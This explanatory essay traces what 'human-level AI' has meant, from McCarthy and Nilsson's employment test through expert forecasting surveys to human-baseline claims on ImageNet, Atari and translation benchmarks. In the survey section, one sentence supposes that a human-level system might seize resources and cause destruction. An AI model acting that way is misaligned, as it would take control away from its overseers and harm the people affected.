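# The term "human-level AI" and what people have meant by it

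## Human-level AI as the original goal of the field

Human-level AI (HLAI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly what a human being can do. The phrase leaves three questions open. The first is which tasks the machine must do and how well, since an average adult and a specialist in each trade set very different standards. The second is how much the machine may cost, since one that matches a bookkeeper at a thousand times the bookkeeper's wage has human-level ability but is too expensive to be useful. The third is whether one system must do all of the tasks or whether a thousand machines with one skill each would count. Two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still dispute whether it is human-level because they have answered these questions differently.

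The more common term today, artificial general intelligence (AGI), refers to AI that can handle a wide range of tasks rather than one, but the comparison with humans carried over to it. Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists among others, describes systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can work wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human intelligence. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin argued in the preface to their edited collection *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) that their term framed the problem more sensibly than "Human-Level Intelligence", since the systems they had in mind need not emulate the human brain. People have mostly ignored this distinction. Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treats the two as one idea in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), and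 Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) combined them in the title *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. But a system might be general and still less intelligent than any human, and a large enough set of narrow machines might match humans at everything although none of them is general.

### McCarthy and the common-sense situation

In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, written in the late 1990s, John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, traced the goal to a 1947 lecture by the mathematician Alan Turing. He credited Allen Newell and Herbert Simon with the first attempt, in 1954, to program a computer for general intelligence. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) said that all the early workers took human level as the goal, and that AI as an industrial technology with limited aims began only in the 1970s. McCarthy was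 a participant, but the record supports his account. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, Nilsson (2010) quotes the conjecture, from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer study, that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. He also quotes a 1957 talk in which Simon predicted machines that could handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

McCarthy complained that slow progress and a demand to exploit existing findings had led many researchers to "mistakenly redefine AI" in ways that left people to do some of the work a human-level program would have to do. MYCIN, a 1974 program he described elsewhere, illustrates the point. It diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than practicing doctors did, provided its users observed its limits. It had entries for bacteria, symptoms and treatments but none for patients, hospitals or death, so the doctor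 using it supplied that knowledge.

The technical part of the paper deals with this missing share of the work. McCarthy used the term *bounded informatic situation* for one in which a person has decided beforehand which phenomena to take into account. Most celestial mechanics is like this. An astronomer computes a comet's path from Newton's law of gravitation and leaves out the gas escaping from the comet and the electromagnetic forces of the solar wind. If those turn out to matter, the astronomer has to notice and make a new theory. Adding probabilities doesn't remove the bounds, since somebody must still fix the set of possible outcomes. McCarthy thought that almost all experimental work in AI up to that time, and maybe all of it, had stayed inside such bounds.

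People generally find themselves in what McCarthy called the *common sense informatic situation*. They know only some of the facts, there is no limit set in advance on which other facts could be relevant, and they cannot fully work out the effects of their actions. McCarthy argued that the key to human-level AI is making systems that succeed in this situation. Such a system may still use bounded theories, and often should, but it has to choose the theory itself and amend it when something unforeseen comes up. This requires *nonmonotonic* reasoning, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, someone told about a bird infers that it flies, then withdraws the conclusion on learning that it is a penguin. It also requires what McCarthy called *elaboration tolerance*, the ability to add a fact to an account without starting the account over.

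His illustration came from a physics journal article about how to grade an exam question that asks students to find the height of a building using a barometer. The intended solution is to read the barometer at the bottom and top of the building and multiply the difference by about 11,000, the ratio of mercury's density to air's, so a fall of one millimeter in the mercury means about eleven meters of building. But a student could also drop the barometer from the roof, time the fall and apply *s* = ½*gt*². Other answers are to compare the barometer's shadow with the building's, lower it on a string and measure the string, offer it to the janitor in exchange for the height, or ignore it, count the stories and multiply by ten feet. Nobody can list in advance all the knowledge that grading these answers may require. Even applying Galileo's law of falling bodies requires knowing that buildings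 have roofs. The intended answer also requires the student to infer that a barometer in a physics course is for measuring air pressure. The student uses common sense to get into the bounded situation, so a programmer who starts a program there has already done the hard part for it.

Of the three open questions, this mainly addresses generality and barely addresses which jobs a machine must do. McCarthy did have a view on cost, but it was a scientific one, unrelated to wages. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he held that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its designers do not yet understand the mechanisms that the task requires. His example was chess, where programs had reached grandmaster level by sheer search. He compared the resulting contests to geneticists giving up their science to race fruit flies.

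McCarthy never turned the criterion into a definition. In *The Future of AI: A Manifesto*, a short 2005 piece in *AI Magazine*, he named human-level AI as the field's long-term goal and called it "still not directly definable". He also gave no date for reaching it. He wrote "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years" on his 2004 slide, because the goal most likely needed fundamental new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come.

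The missing definition can be interpreted as an application of the earlier paper's doctrine that looking for a precise definition of an inherently approximate concept is a waste of time. No fact settles which rocks belong to Mount Everest, yet Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay definitely climbed it in 1953. Similarly, the boundaries of human-level AI may be vague, but a chess program is certainly nowhere near it. However, McCarthy did not apply the doctrine to his own goal in that paper, and the word "still" in the manifesto is evidence against this interpretation. So is his 2007 answer to the question of whether intelligence has a solid definition that makes no reference to humans. He wrote "Not yet," because researchers could not yet characterize in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent, which suggests that he expected a definition eventually.

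In the meantime the manifesto gave playing Go at master level and learning science from the Internet as examples of things people could do and the best programs could not. Machines can now do both. McCarthy had called Go a "scandalous weakness" and blamed it on programs lacking a mechanism that human players use, which is to divide a position into parts, analyze each and then consider how the parts interact. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and two years later DeepMind's researchers reported a single algorithm that had mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Hardly anyone took this to be human-level AI. *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists Go among the games and tasks in which programs had approached or passed human performance, but for which nobody would claim human-level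 AI. Mastering Go was poor evidence that machines had reached human level, even though their earlier inability to play it well had been good evidence that they were below it.

Learning science from the Internet is harder to dismiss. In 2007 McCarthy judged that programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Nilsson's history, finished two years later, describes the state of the art, a University of Washington program called TextRunner that could extract a three-part record from a sentence about the founding of eBay, listing the company, the relation and the founder. Large language models now learn much of written science from web text and can answer difficult questions about it. McCarthy said in his 2004 slides that bigger neural nets would not suffice for human-level AI. These models are much bigger neural nets, though they also use new designs. His list of requirements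 also included that a human-level agent revise its own concepts when it faces new problems, without depending on a human to do it.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, another of the field's pioneers at Stanford, published "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" in *AI Magazine* in 2005, in the same anniversary issue as McCarthy's manifesto. The essay's central claim is that real human-level AI would necessarily imply that machines could do most of the tasks that humans perform for pay. Nilsson therefore proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass it, programs must be able to do the jobs that humans ordinarily do, and Nilsson measured progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Goertzel remarks in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that Nilsson cared whether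 a machine could do the useful things that people do, not whether it could fool anybody.

The jobs came from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500, according to Nilsson's (2008) lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. The essay printed a sample of 22, including financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, security guard, and marriage and family counselor. At least half of the sampled jobs require manual work, so no program confined to text could come close to passing. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, which reprints the sample, points out that the entry for maids and housekeeping cleaners alone includes a well-known robot challenge, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult. He replied, "Just what do you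 think human-level AI means?", since humans do all of those jobs. In the same issue, Cohen's (2005) *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* noted that complaints against Turing's test tend, paradoxically, to come with demands for even more encompassing tests.

Nilsson then adjusted the test to measure whether machines can do a job, rather than whether they have been given it. Many of today's jobs will disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did, and employers may keep people on for all sorts of reasons. Muehlhauser suggested running the test by listing economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and having the machine take them all. He conceded that this is a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs.

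The employment test specifies the tasks (paid jobs) and the standard (acceptable performance), but not the cost. Later survey definitions added cost by requiring machines to work more cheaply than people. A plain fraction of job titles also gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople, although there are vastly more salespeople. It also scores only whole jobs, even though a job consists of many tasks. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson observes that an AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist and still leave 26 other tasks of the job undone, such as comforting a worried patient. He and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found many in which the machine learning of the time could do some of the tasks, but none in which it could do them all. That result scores zero on Nilsson's scale, however much work machines had taken over. Later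 tests such as the Remote Labor Index avoid this problem by scoring individual projects.

A more serious problem with the test is generality. Suppose that 1,500 engineering teams each build one machine for one job on the list. Machines can then do every job on it, so the test is passed, even though there is no general intelligence anywhere in the collection. Nilsson's central claim in the essay is that if there is human-level AI, then machines can do most paid work. The test needs the converse, that if machines can do most paid work, then there is human-level AI, and this does not follow from his claim. Failing the employment test is therefore strong evidence that human-level AI has not arrived, but passing it shows only that machines can do the work, not what sort of machines they are. Nilsson seems to have been aware of this, since he wrote in his 2010 book that for him HLAI implies "(at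 least)" knowing how to build artifacts that do what people now get paid for.

In the essay, Nilsson rejected building special-purpose systems and urged researchers to develop general-purpose, educable ones that could learn any of the thousands of jobs humans do. He proposed starting with a system that has a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and teaching it the rest. The idea goes back to Turing, who proposed in 1950 to simulate a child's mind and then educate it. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) had predicted that general programs, which he called "habile" systems, would use specialized ones as tools, much as people do.

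Nilsson's 1996 challenge to build a robot that runs errands in an ordinary office building best shows why he thought narrow machines would not suffice. The robot must do any task that people could reasonably expect of something with its sensors and limbs, and it must work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson did not think the builders could foresee every task the occupants would come up with, so the robot would have to plan and learn for itself. McCarthy's barometer example makes the same point, that nobody can list everything a job will require in advance.

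This only partly answers the objection. It relies on a prediction that the narrow route will fail in practice. If the prediction is right, a high score does indirectly indicate generality, but the prediction is not part of the test. One could fix the test by holding back some of the jobs until after the machines are built, and preferably by including jobs that did not exist before. The buggy whip example also supports this change, since a fixed set of narrow machines falls behind whenever the list of jobs changes, while an educable system need not. In any case, Adams and colleagues adopted Nilsson's entire statement, including the call for educable systems, as the working goal of their roadmap to AGI.

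### The objection to imitating workers

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford did not think machines able to do paid human work were worth aiming for. They wanted to move the Turing test "from the textbooks to the history books", and by Nilsson's account they also rejected human-level AI as a goal. They argued that programs already outperform people in many areas, that aircraft fly without mimicking birds, and that there is no shortage of humans. Nilsson replied that scientists would keep building models of the brain to understand it, and that the prospect of replacing expensive people with cheaper machines would prove irresistible however many people there were.

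Brynjolfsson accepts that the goal is strongly attractive and sees that as the problem. He uses HLAI to mean "human-like" AI because he thinks "human-level" wrongly suggests a single scale of intelligence, perhaps with humans at the top; a 1970s pocket calculator already beats everyone at multiplication. He distinguishes automation, where a machine takes over what a worker does, from augmentation, where it lets a worker do something new. Augmented workers remain indispensable and can bargain for a share of the proceeds, which replaced workers cannot do. Labor productivity doesn't distinguish the two, because it is output divided by hours worked and goes to infinity as the hours go to zero, no matter who collects the output. The "Turing Trap" is the state in which wealth and power have concentrated in the owners of the machines and everyone else has lost the means to change it. Brynjolfsson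 argues that technologists, businesspeople and policymakers all have excessive incentives to move toward it.

He also argues that automation is the less valuable course. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job Greeks did at the time, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had a life of leisure and as many clay pots as they wanted, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from goods and services that did not yet exist.

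This second argument has little force against the educable system that Nilsson was asking for. Daedalus's machines do only the jobs of his own day, whereas a machine that could do whatever people can do could also do what people did in the following 3,500 years, including inventing the medicine. The thought experiment does count against swapping machines into existing jobs, and against an employment test with a closed list. The argument about power, however, gets stronger as the machine gets more general. Brynjolfsson's reassuring cases all depend on some new task for which people are still needed. The jet engine, for example, made each pilot far more productive, which increased demand for air travel so much that the number of pilots grew. Brynjolfsson himself says that past experience does not guarantee that this will continue.

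Nilsson saw the same danger but was calmer about it. He wrote that society would need to find ways to give its members a just share of the wealth that machines create. He cited the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that wages might fall too low for most people to live on, yet a small part of the increased wealth could keep everyone in comfort. Brynjolfsson agrees that a fully automated economy could in principle share its output widely, but he doubts that the sharing would last once the people who depend on it have no bargaining power left.

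## Expert surveys and the move to "high-level machine intelligence"

Forecasters need a definite event to predict, although a research goal can stay undefined for decades, as McCarthy's did. Suppose a hundred experts are asked when human-level AI will arrive, and half of them picture a program that talks like an adult while the other half picture a machine that can do a surgeon's job. Their answers may differ by decades even if they agree about how fast the technology is moving, and the median answer would not be an estimate for either event. Survey designers have therefore looked for wording that all respondents interpret the same way. In *FAQ*, a defense of the surveys she has led for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace describes asking test respondents to say aloud what they think each question means.

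### The early polls

Donald Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. They estimated how many years away a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" was. Michie printed the results only as a graph, and later authors have disagreed about the numbers. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, list 0% of answers for five years, 1% for ten, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These add up to 62%, so more than a third of the answers would be missing.

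The figures are almost certainly head counts, not percentages. Stuart's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives nearly the same numbers as counts of people (0, 1, 16, 20 and 26, for a total of 63). Muehlhauser (2016), using a 1973 table, puts the shares at 27% for twenty years or less, 32% for twenty to fifty and 42% for longer, which match the 63 answers to within a percentage point. So about two fifths of the respondents, not a quarter, expected a wait of more than fifty years.

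The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that this is a longer wait than respondents gave in almost all later surveys, which counts against the view that early researchers were always wildly optimistic. She adds that respondents who thought thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty, since there were only five options. Although 2022 has passed, there is no agreed way to score the forecast, because "adult human level" does not specify what the machine has to do.

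In 2006 the organizers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer study, polled their audience with wireless voting devices. They never published the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them. One question, which echoed the original Dartmouth conjecture, asked for the earliest time at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 voters, 41% chose more than fifty years and another 41% chose never. On another question that day, only 14% of 110 voters said that people would never understand the architecture of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. The two results are compatible, since a voter might believe that machines could think but never feel, but they show how much a phrase like "every aspect" can change the answer.

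Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel put the phrase "human-level AI" in the title of their paper but asked about three more specific achievements. The 21 respondents, all from a 2009 conference on AGI, gave median dates for a 50% chance of each: 2030 for a machine passing a third-grade exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing Nobel-quality research. The dates carry little weight because they come from a small group of enthusiasts, but the fifteen-year spread is informative because someone could reasonably call any of the three achievements "human-level".

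Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed people at a single conference in 2011. They asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "human-level machine intelligence", assuming no global catastrophe. Thirty-five people replied, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2050. A table in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* gives 2028 for a 10% chance and 2150 for 90%. The question did not define "human-level", so some of that range may come from respondents imagining different machines.

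### Müller and Bostrom's new term

When Müller and Bostrom designed a larger survey in 2012, they dropped "human-level", which they called a "rather elusive notion that generates resistance". They also avoided "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity", because respondents would associate those terms with particular groups and opinions. Instead, they coined *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) and defined it only by what the machine could do. To qualify, a system must be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

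This is close to Nilsson's employment test with a passing threshold added, and it has the same problem with weighting common and rare jobs. Müller and Bostrom later wrote that they should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions that most working people have. One expert also had trouble with the standard of performance, writing back that they could not say what a typical human was, but Müller and Bostrom persuaded them to answer.

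They invited 549 people and received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, later than the median because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled the mean up. Seven people said the chance would never reach 50%, and the averages exclude them.

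The 2040 figure depends heavily on who replied. The largest group, with 72 replies, had a median of 2040. It came from two conferences in Oxford on AGI, whose participants thought the field should return to general intelligence. The median was 2048 for participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 for both members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in the field.

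The old phrase soon returned. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* cites Bostrom as describing the same question as one about "human-level machine intelligence". This has the same initials as "high-level machine intelligence", so it is easy to miss that the survey had deliberately avoided the old phrase.

### Adding cost and "every task"

Müller and Bostrom's definition doesn't specify a cost. AI Impacts (2014) distinguished AI that can reproduce what a human does at any cost from AI that can do so at human cost, and argued that each matters for different questions. A single machine that costs ten billion dollars a year to run is already relevant to how people will react to human-level AI, or whether such a system might seize resources and cause destruction, but it will not replace anyone in an ordinary job. To matter for forecasts about the labor market or very fast economic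 growth, the machine has to be about as cheap as a person.

The same page discusses how closely a machine must match people. If machines replaced every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply, they would still be below human level by a strict standard. If a few customers insisted on human waiters, machines would fail a requirement to replace people in all economically useful work, but for a reason that hardly matters.

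In 2016, Grace and her collaborators surveyed machine learning researchers and kept the name HLMI but changed the definition. In their version, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives one reason for the change, a fear that people had taken the earlier definition to mean a relatively low level of performance.

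The Grace definition is much harder to meet than Müller and Bostrom's. A machine that did 90% of professions as well as a typical worker, but cost twice the worker's wage, would be HLMI by Müller and Bostrom's definition. It would fail the Grace definition on the range of tasks, the quality of the work and the cost. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, acknowledges that its definition is more demanding and that, other things being equal, the earlier surveys should give earlier dates.

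However, the new definition is looser about generality. Müller and Bostrom asked about one machine that could do most professions, whereas the Grace definition refers to "machines". Taken literally, a separate narrow machine for every task would satisfy it, just as a collection of narrow machines could pass Nilsson's test.

The 2016 survey received replies from 352 of 1,634 authors at two leading machine learning conferences. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found where the average reached 50%. Müller and Bostrom instead took the median of the years people gave. The comparable figure from the 2016 survey is 2057, seventeen years later than theirs. The stricter definition may account for much of that difference, but the respondents also changed, from a mixture dominated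 by conference participants to published machine learning researchers, and comparing the surveys does not show how much each change contributed.

### Tasks and occupations

Some of the 2016 respondents got a different question, about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of asking both questions again in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%, although only 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. The years below are when the aggregate forecast reaches 50%.

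| Survey | Respondents | HLMI (Grace definition) | FAOL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecasts put HLMI between 69 and 104 years before the automation of every occupation, though the dates in the two columns ought to be close together. An occupation is either a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. If anything, HLMI should come later, since some tasks belong to no occupation. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap.

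They do mention some possible explanations. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about FAOL also had to predict first when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then do the same for an occupation they expected to be among the last. The 2016 answers suggest that this order mattered. Among people asked when the chance would reach 50%, the median answer was 100 years for the late occupation they had thought of, 90 years for all occupations and 40 years for HLMI. It looks as if respondents thought of the hardest job and then gave roughly the same date for everything. Even the ten-year difference is inconsistent, because the late occupation is one of "all occupations" and so cannot take longer to become automatable than they do. This explanation is only a guess,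 though, since everyone who answered about FAOL had gone through the specific jobs first.

Another explanation is that some respondents took FAOL to mean that machines had actually replaced workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this mistake, describing FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The FAOL question in the 2023 survey has the same instruction as the HLMI question, "Think feasibility, not adoption". If professional analysts can misread the definition with time to study it, some respondents taking a short survey probably did too.

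Even the HLMI forecast depends on how the question is asked. The 2023 survey asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Both groups saw the same definition, but the first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years and the second group's within 34. Because the wording stayed nearly the same from year to year, the surveys are better evidence of how opinion changed than of when HLMI will arrive. The HLMI forecast moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and even the second group's 34 years was shorter than the combined 37-year forecast from 2022.

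Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025 she wrote in the forum thread *AI researcher surveys with similar results to Katja Grace* that the results should be out soon. They had apparently not appeared by early 2026, when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one.

### The definitions in use in 2026

Newer forecasts have changed the event again. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* expands HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", the phrase that Müller and Bostrom had set out to avoid, and defines it as AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition drops both physical work and the cost condition. Participants in the project's 2025 forecasting survey gave a median of 2030, seventeen years earlier than the 2023 figure for the Grace definition. The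 difference doesn't measure how much expert opinion has moved, because the event is easier to achieve and the participants were volunteers in a forecasting contest, not a sample of published AI researchers.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, uses the term AGI and defines it in more detail. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system must be commercially available and must beat a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The numbers remove the ambiguity of "most" and "typical", although a footnote in the report gives a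 looser summary that mentions top human performance and leaves out cost.

The median expert year was 2050, assuming that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel had first estimated the probability of that agreement, and the median expert put it at 80%. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore only about 40% (80% × 50%). The experts' 75% point was 2065, which gives an overall chance of about 60%, so the chance reaches one half somewhere between those years. The forecast is also for agreement among panelists, which might come some time after the system itself.

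| Definition | Work covered | Standard | Cost limit | Must one system do it all? | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: HLMI | Most human professions | At least as good as a typical human | None | Yes | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues: HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | No | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues: FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | No | 2116 |
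| AI Futures Project: HLMI | Every cognitive task | Better than humans | None | Not stated | 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute: AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Five times human cost | Yes | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Whether a machine counts can depend on cost alone. Suppose a company sells a single system, robot body included, that meets every performance standard in the table, and that a human worker costs $50 an hour. If the system costs $200 for the same hour's work, it is HLMI for Müller and Bostrom and for the AI Futures Project, neither of which sets a price limit. It is also AGI by the panel's definition, which allows up to $250. It is not HLMI for Grace and colleagues, and it does not bring about FAOL, since both require a price below $50. At $500, it meets only the two definitions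 without a cost limit. At either price, the system is human-level at any cost in AI Impacts' terms, but not human-level at human cost.

This assumes that every worker earns the same. If the system costs $200 an hour whatever it does, and the panel's limit applies to each job separately, it is too expensive for any non-physical job that costs an employer less than $40 an hour. The Grace definition of HLMI is stricter. A system that costs $40 an hour would undercut the $50 worker but not a dishwasher who costs $15, and dishwashing is one of the tasks that machines must do more cheaply than people.

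## Claims of human-level performance on tests

Tests involve existing machines, whereas the expert surveys are about machines that do not exist yet. Researchers give a machine and people the same fixed task and compare their scores. The people's score is the *human baseline*.

Claims about test performance are the most concrete use of "human-level". Counting how many photographs a program labels correctly requires no theory of intelligence and no forecast. Another laboratory can repeat the count or test a later program on the same photographs. A human baseline also makes the score easier to interpret. Few readers could say whether a 5% error rate is good on a test with a thousand categories without knowing how often a practiced person makes mistakes on it.

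A claim of human-level performance on a test always compares the machine with a particular group of people, working under particular conditions and scored in a particular way. Changing any of these can change whether the same machine counts as human-level.

### Image recognition

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported the first result to surpass human-level performance on ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program gets five guesses per picture, and its error rate is the share of pictures for which no guess matches the official label. The paper's system had an error rate of 4.94%, compared with a human error rate of 5.1%.

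The human figure came from the contest's organizers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a web page that showed each picture beside a list of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each category, and reports results for two people who used it. The first practiced on 500 images and labeled 1,500, at about a minute each. The second practiced on 100 and labeled 258. Nearly half of the second person's errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list. The organizers compared both people with GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014.

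| Human baseline | Images | Human error | GoogLeNet's error on the same images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First annotator | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Correct if either annotator was right | 204 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The 5.1% human error rate is one person's score. The gap between it and the 2015 system's 4.94% is two or three pictures out of 1,500, and sampling error alone could move the person's rate by about a percentage point either way, so the result was effectively a tie with one well-practiced annotator. GoogLeNet would already have surpassed human level in 2014 if the second annotator had been the baseline. If the two annotators had been scored as a team, the 2015 system would still have had about twice the human error rate.

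The test also rewards the unusual skill of telling apart similar categories, including more than 120 breeds of dog. Fine distinctions of this kind accounted for 37% of the first annotator's errors. GoogLeNet often missed small or thin objects, such as the sunglasses on a standing person, a mistake the annotator never made. He and his colleagues wrote that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general.

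The official labels also contain errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the contest's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. If the test images are similar, anyone with a 5% error rate must have received credit for including the wrong official label among their five guesses on at least 7% of the pictures. A difference of 0.16 percentage points could easily come from how often each contestant happened to match a wrong label.

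### Atari games

In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described DQN, a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. A score of 400 may be excellent in one game and terrible in another, so they put all the games on one scale:

normalized score = 100 × (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

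"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" (2015) scored DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, on a scale where pressing buttons at random gives 0% and matching a professional games tester gives 100%. The paper counted 75% or more as human-level, which DQN reached in 29 games. A program could therefore be "human-level" while clearly losing to the tester. The tester had about two hours to practice each game, while DQN had the equivalent of 38 days of play.

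Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, compared programs with the human world record instead of the tester's score. They could find records for 58 games. On the old scale, where random play is 0% and the tester's score is 100%, the median record was about 4,400%. Suppose random play scores 100 points in a game and the tester scores 1,100. A program that scores 850 gets 75% on the old scale and counts as human-level. If the world record is 44,100 points, which is 4,400% on that scale, the same program gets 1.7% when measured against the record.

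The effect on real programs was just as large. Rainbow, an improved successor to DQN, had a median of about 200% when measured against the tester but only 4.2% against the records, and it beat the record in only two games. The comparison is partly unfair, since record holders played for hours and programs were usually limited to 30 minutes. But when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter rules, removing the time limit raised its median only from 2.61% to 2.83%.

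Later programs beat the tester in all 57 games of the usual set, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argued that world records represent the human level better. But a record is the best result anyone has registered, and nearly everyone who has played the game would fall short of it. A record is the right comparison for a claim that a program is superhuman, but the tester is better for a claim that it plays about as well as a competent person, and several testers would be better still.

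### Chinese-English translation

A sentence can have many good translations, so somebody has to judge the quality. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) said that a system reaches human parity if there is "no statistically significant difference" between the scores that judges give its translations and the scores they give human ones. Their judges were bilingual crowd workers, who saw one Chinese sentence and one English version at a time and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. One of the Microsoft systems averaged 69.0 and a new translation by professionals averaged 68.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

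The test set came with an older human translation, which averaged 62.1, significantly worse than the Microsoft systems. If the researchers had used it as their only baseline, they could have claimed superhuman performance. They knew that it contained errors and ordered the new translation.

Their definition makes parity easier to show when the evidence is weaker, because with few judgments even a real difference will not be significant. This happened in their own data with a third human version, which translators had made by correcting the output of Google Translate. Its scores were not significantly different from those of the professional translation in two of the three rounds of judging, but they were significantly worse when all three rounds were combined. The main result rests on the combined data, with at least 1,827 judgments per version, so this objection does not invalidate it. A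 better definition would still fix in advance how small a difference counts as equal, and require evidence that the true difference is smaller than that.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk retested the claim later in 2018, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* They had professional translators compare Microsoft's output with the human translation, sometimes as single sentences and sometimes as whole articles. The translators had no significant preference on accuracy when they compared single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they compared whole articles. They preferred the human version's English in both cases.

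Professionals judged both formats, so their expertise alone cannot explain why the verdict on accuracy changed. Some errors are noticeable only in a whole article. For example, if a system gives the same company two different English names in consecutive sentences, each sentence may look fine by itself, but someone reading the article will think there are two companies. People normally read articles, so the whole-article test is closer to what most readers would understand by translating as well as a human.

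### Reviews of human baselines

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi et al., 2023) examines the human baselines for two well-known benchmarks of language understanding, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. The best systems outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks.

On almost all of the tasks, the systems answered the full test, while people answered only a sample. For six tasks the sample was 100 questions, which in one case was 3% of the test. People were paid between $3.60 and $23.75 an hour, but nobody reported the pay for one task. On that task, people got 18% of the yes-or-no judgments wrong, which may be due more to their motivation than to their reading ability.

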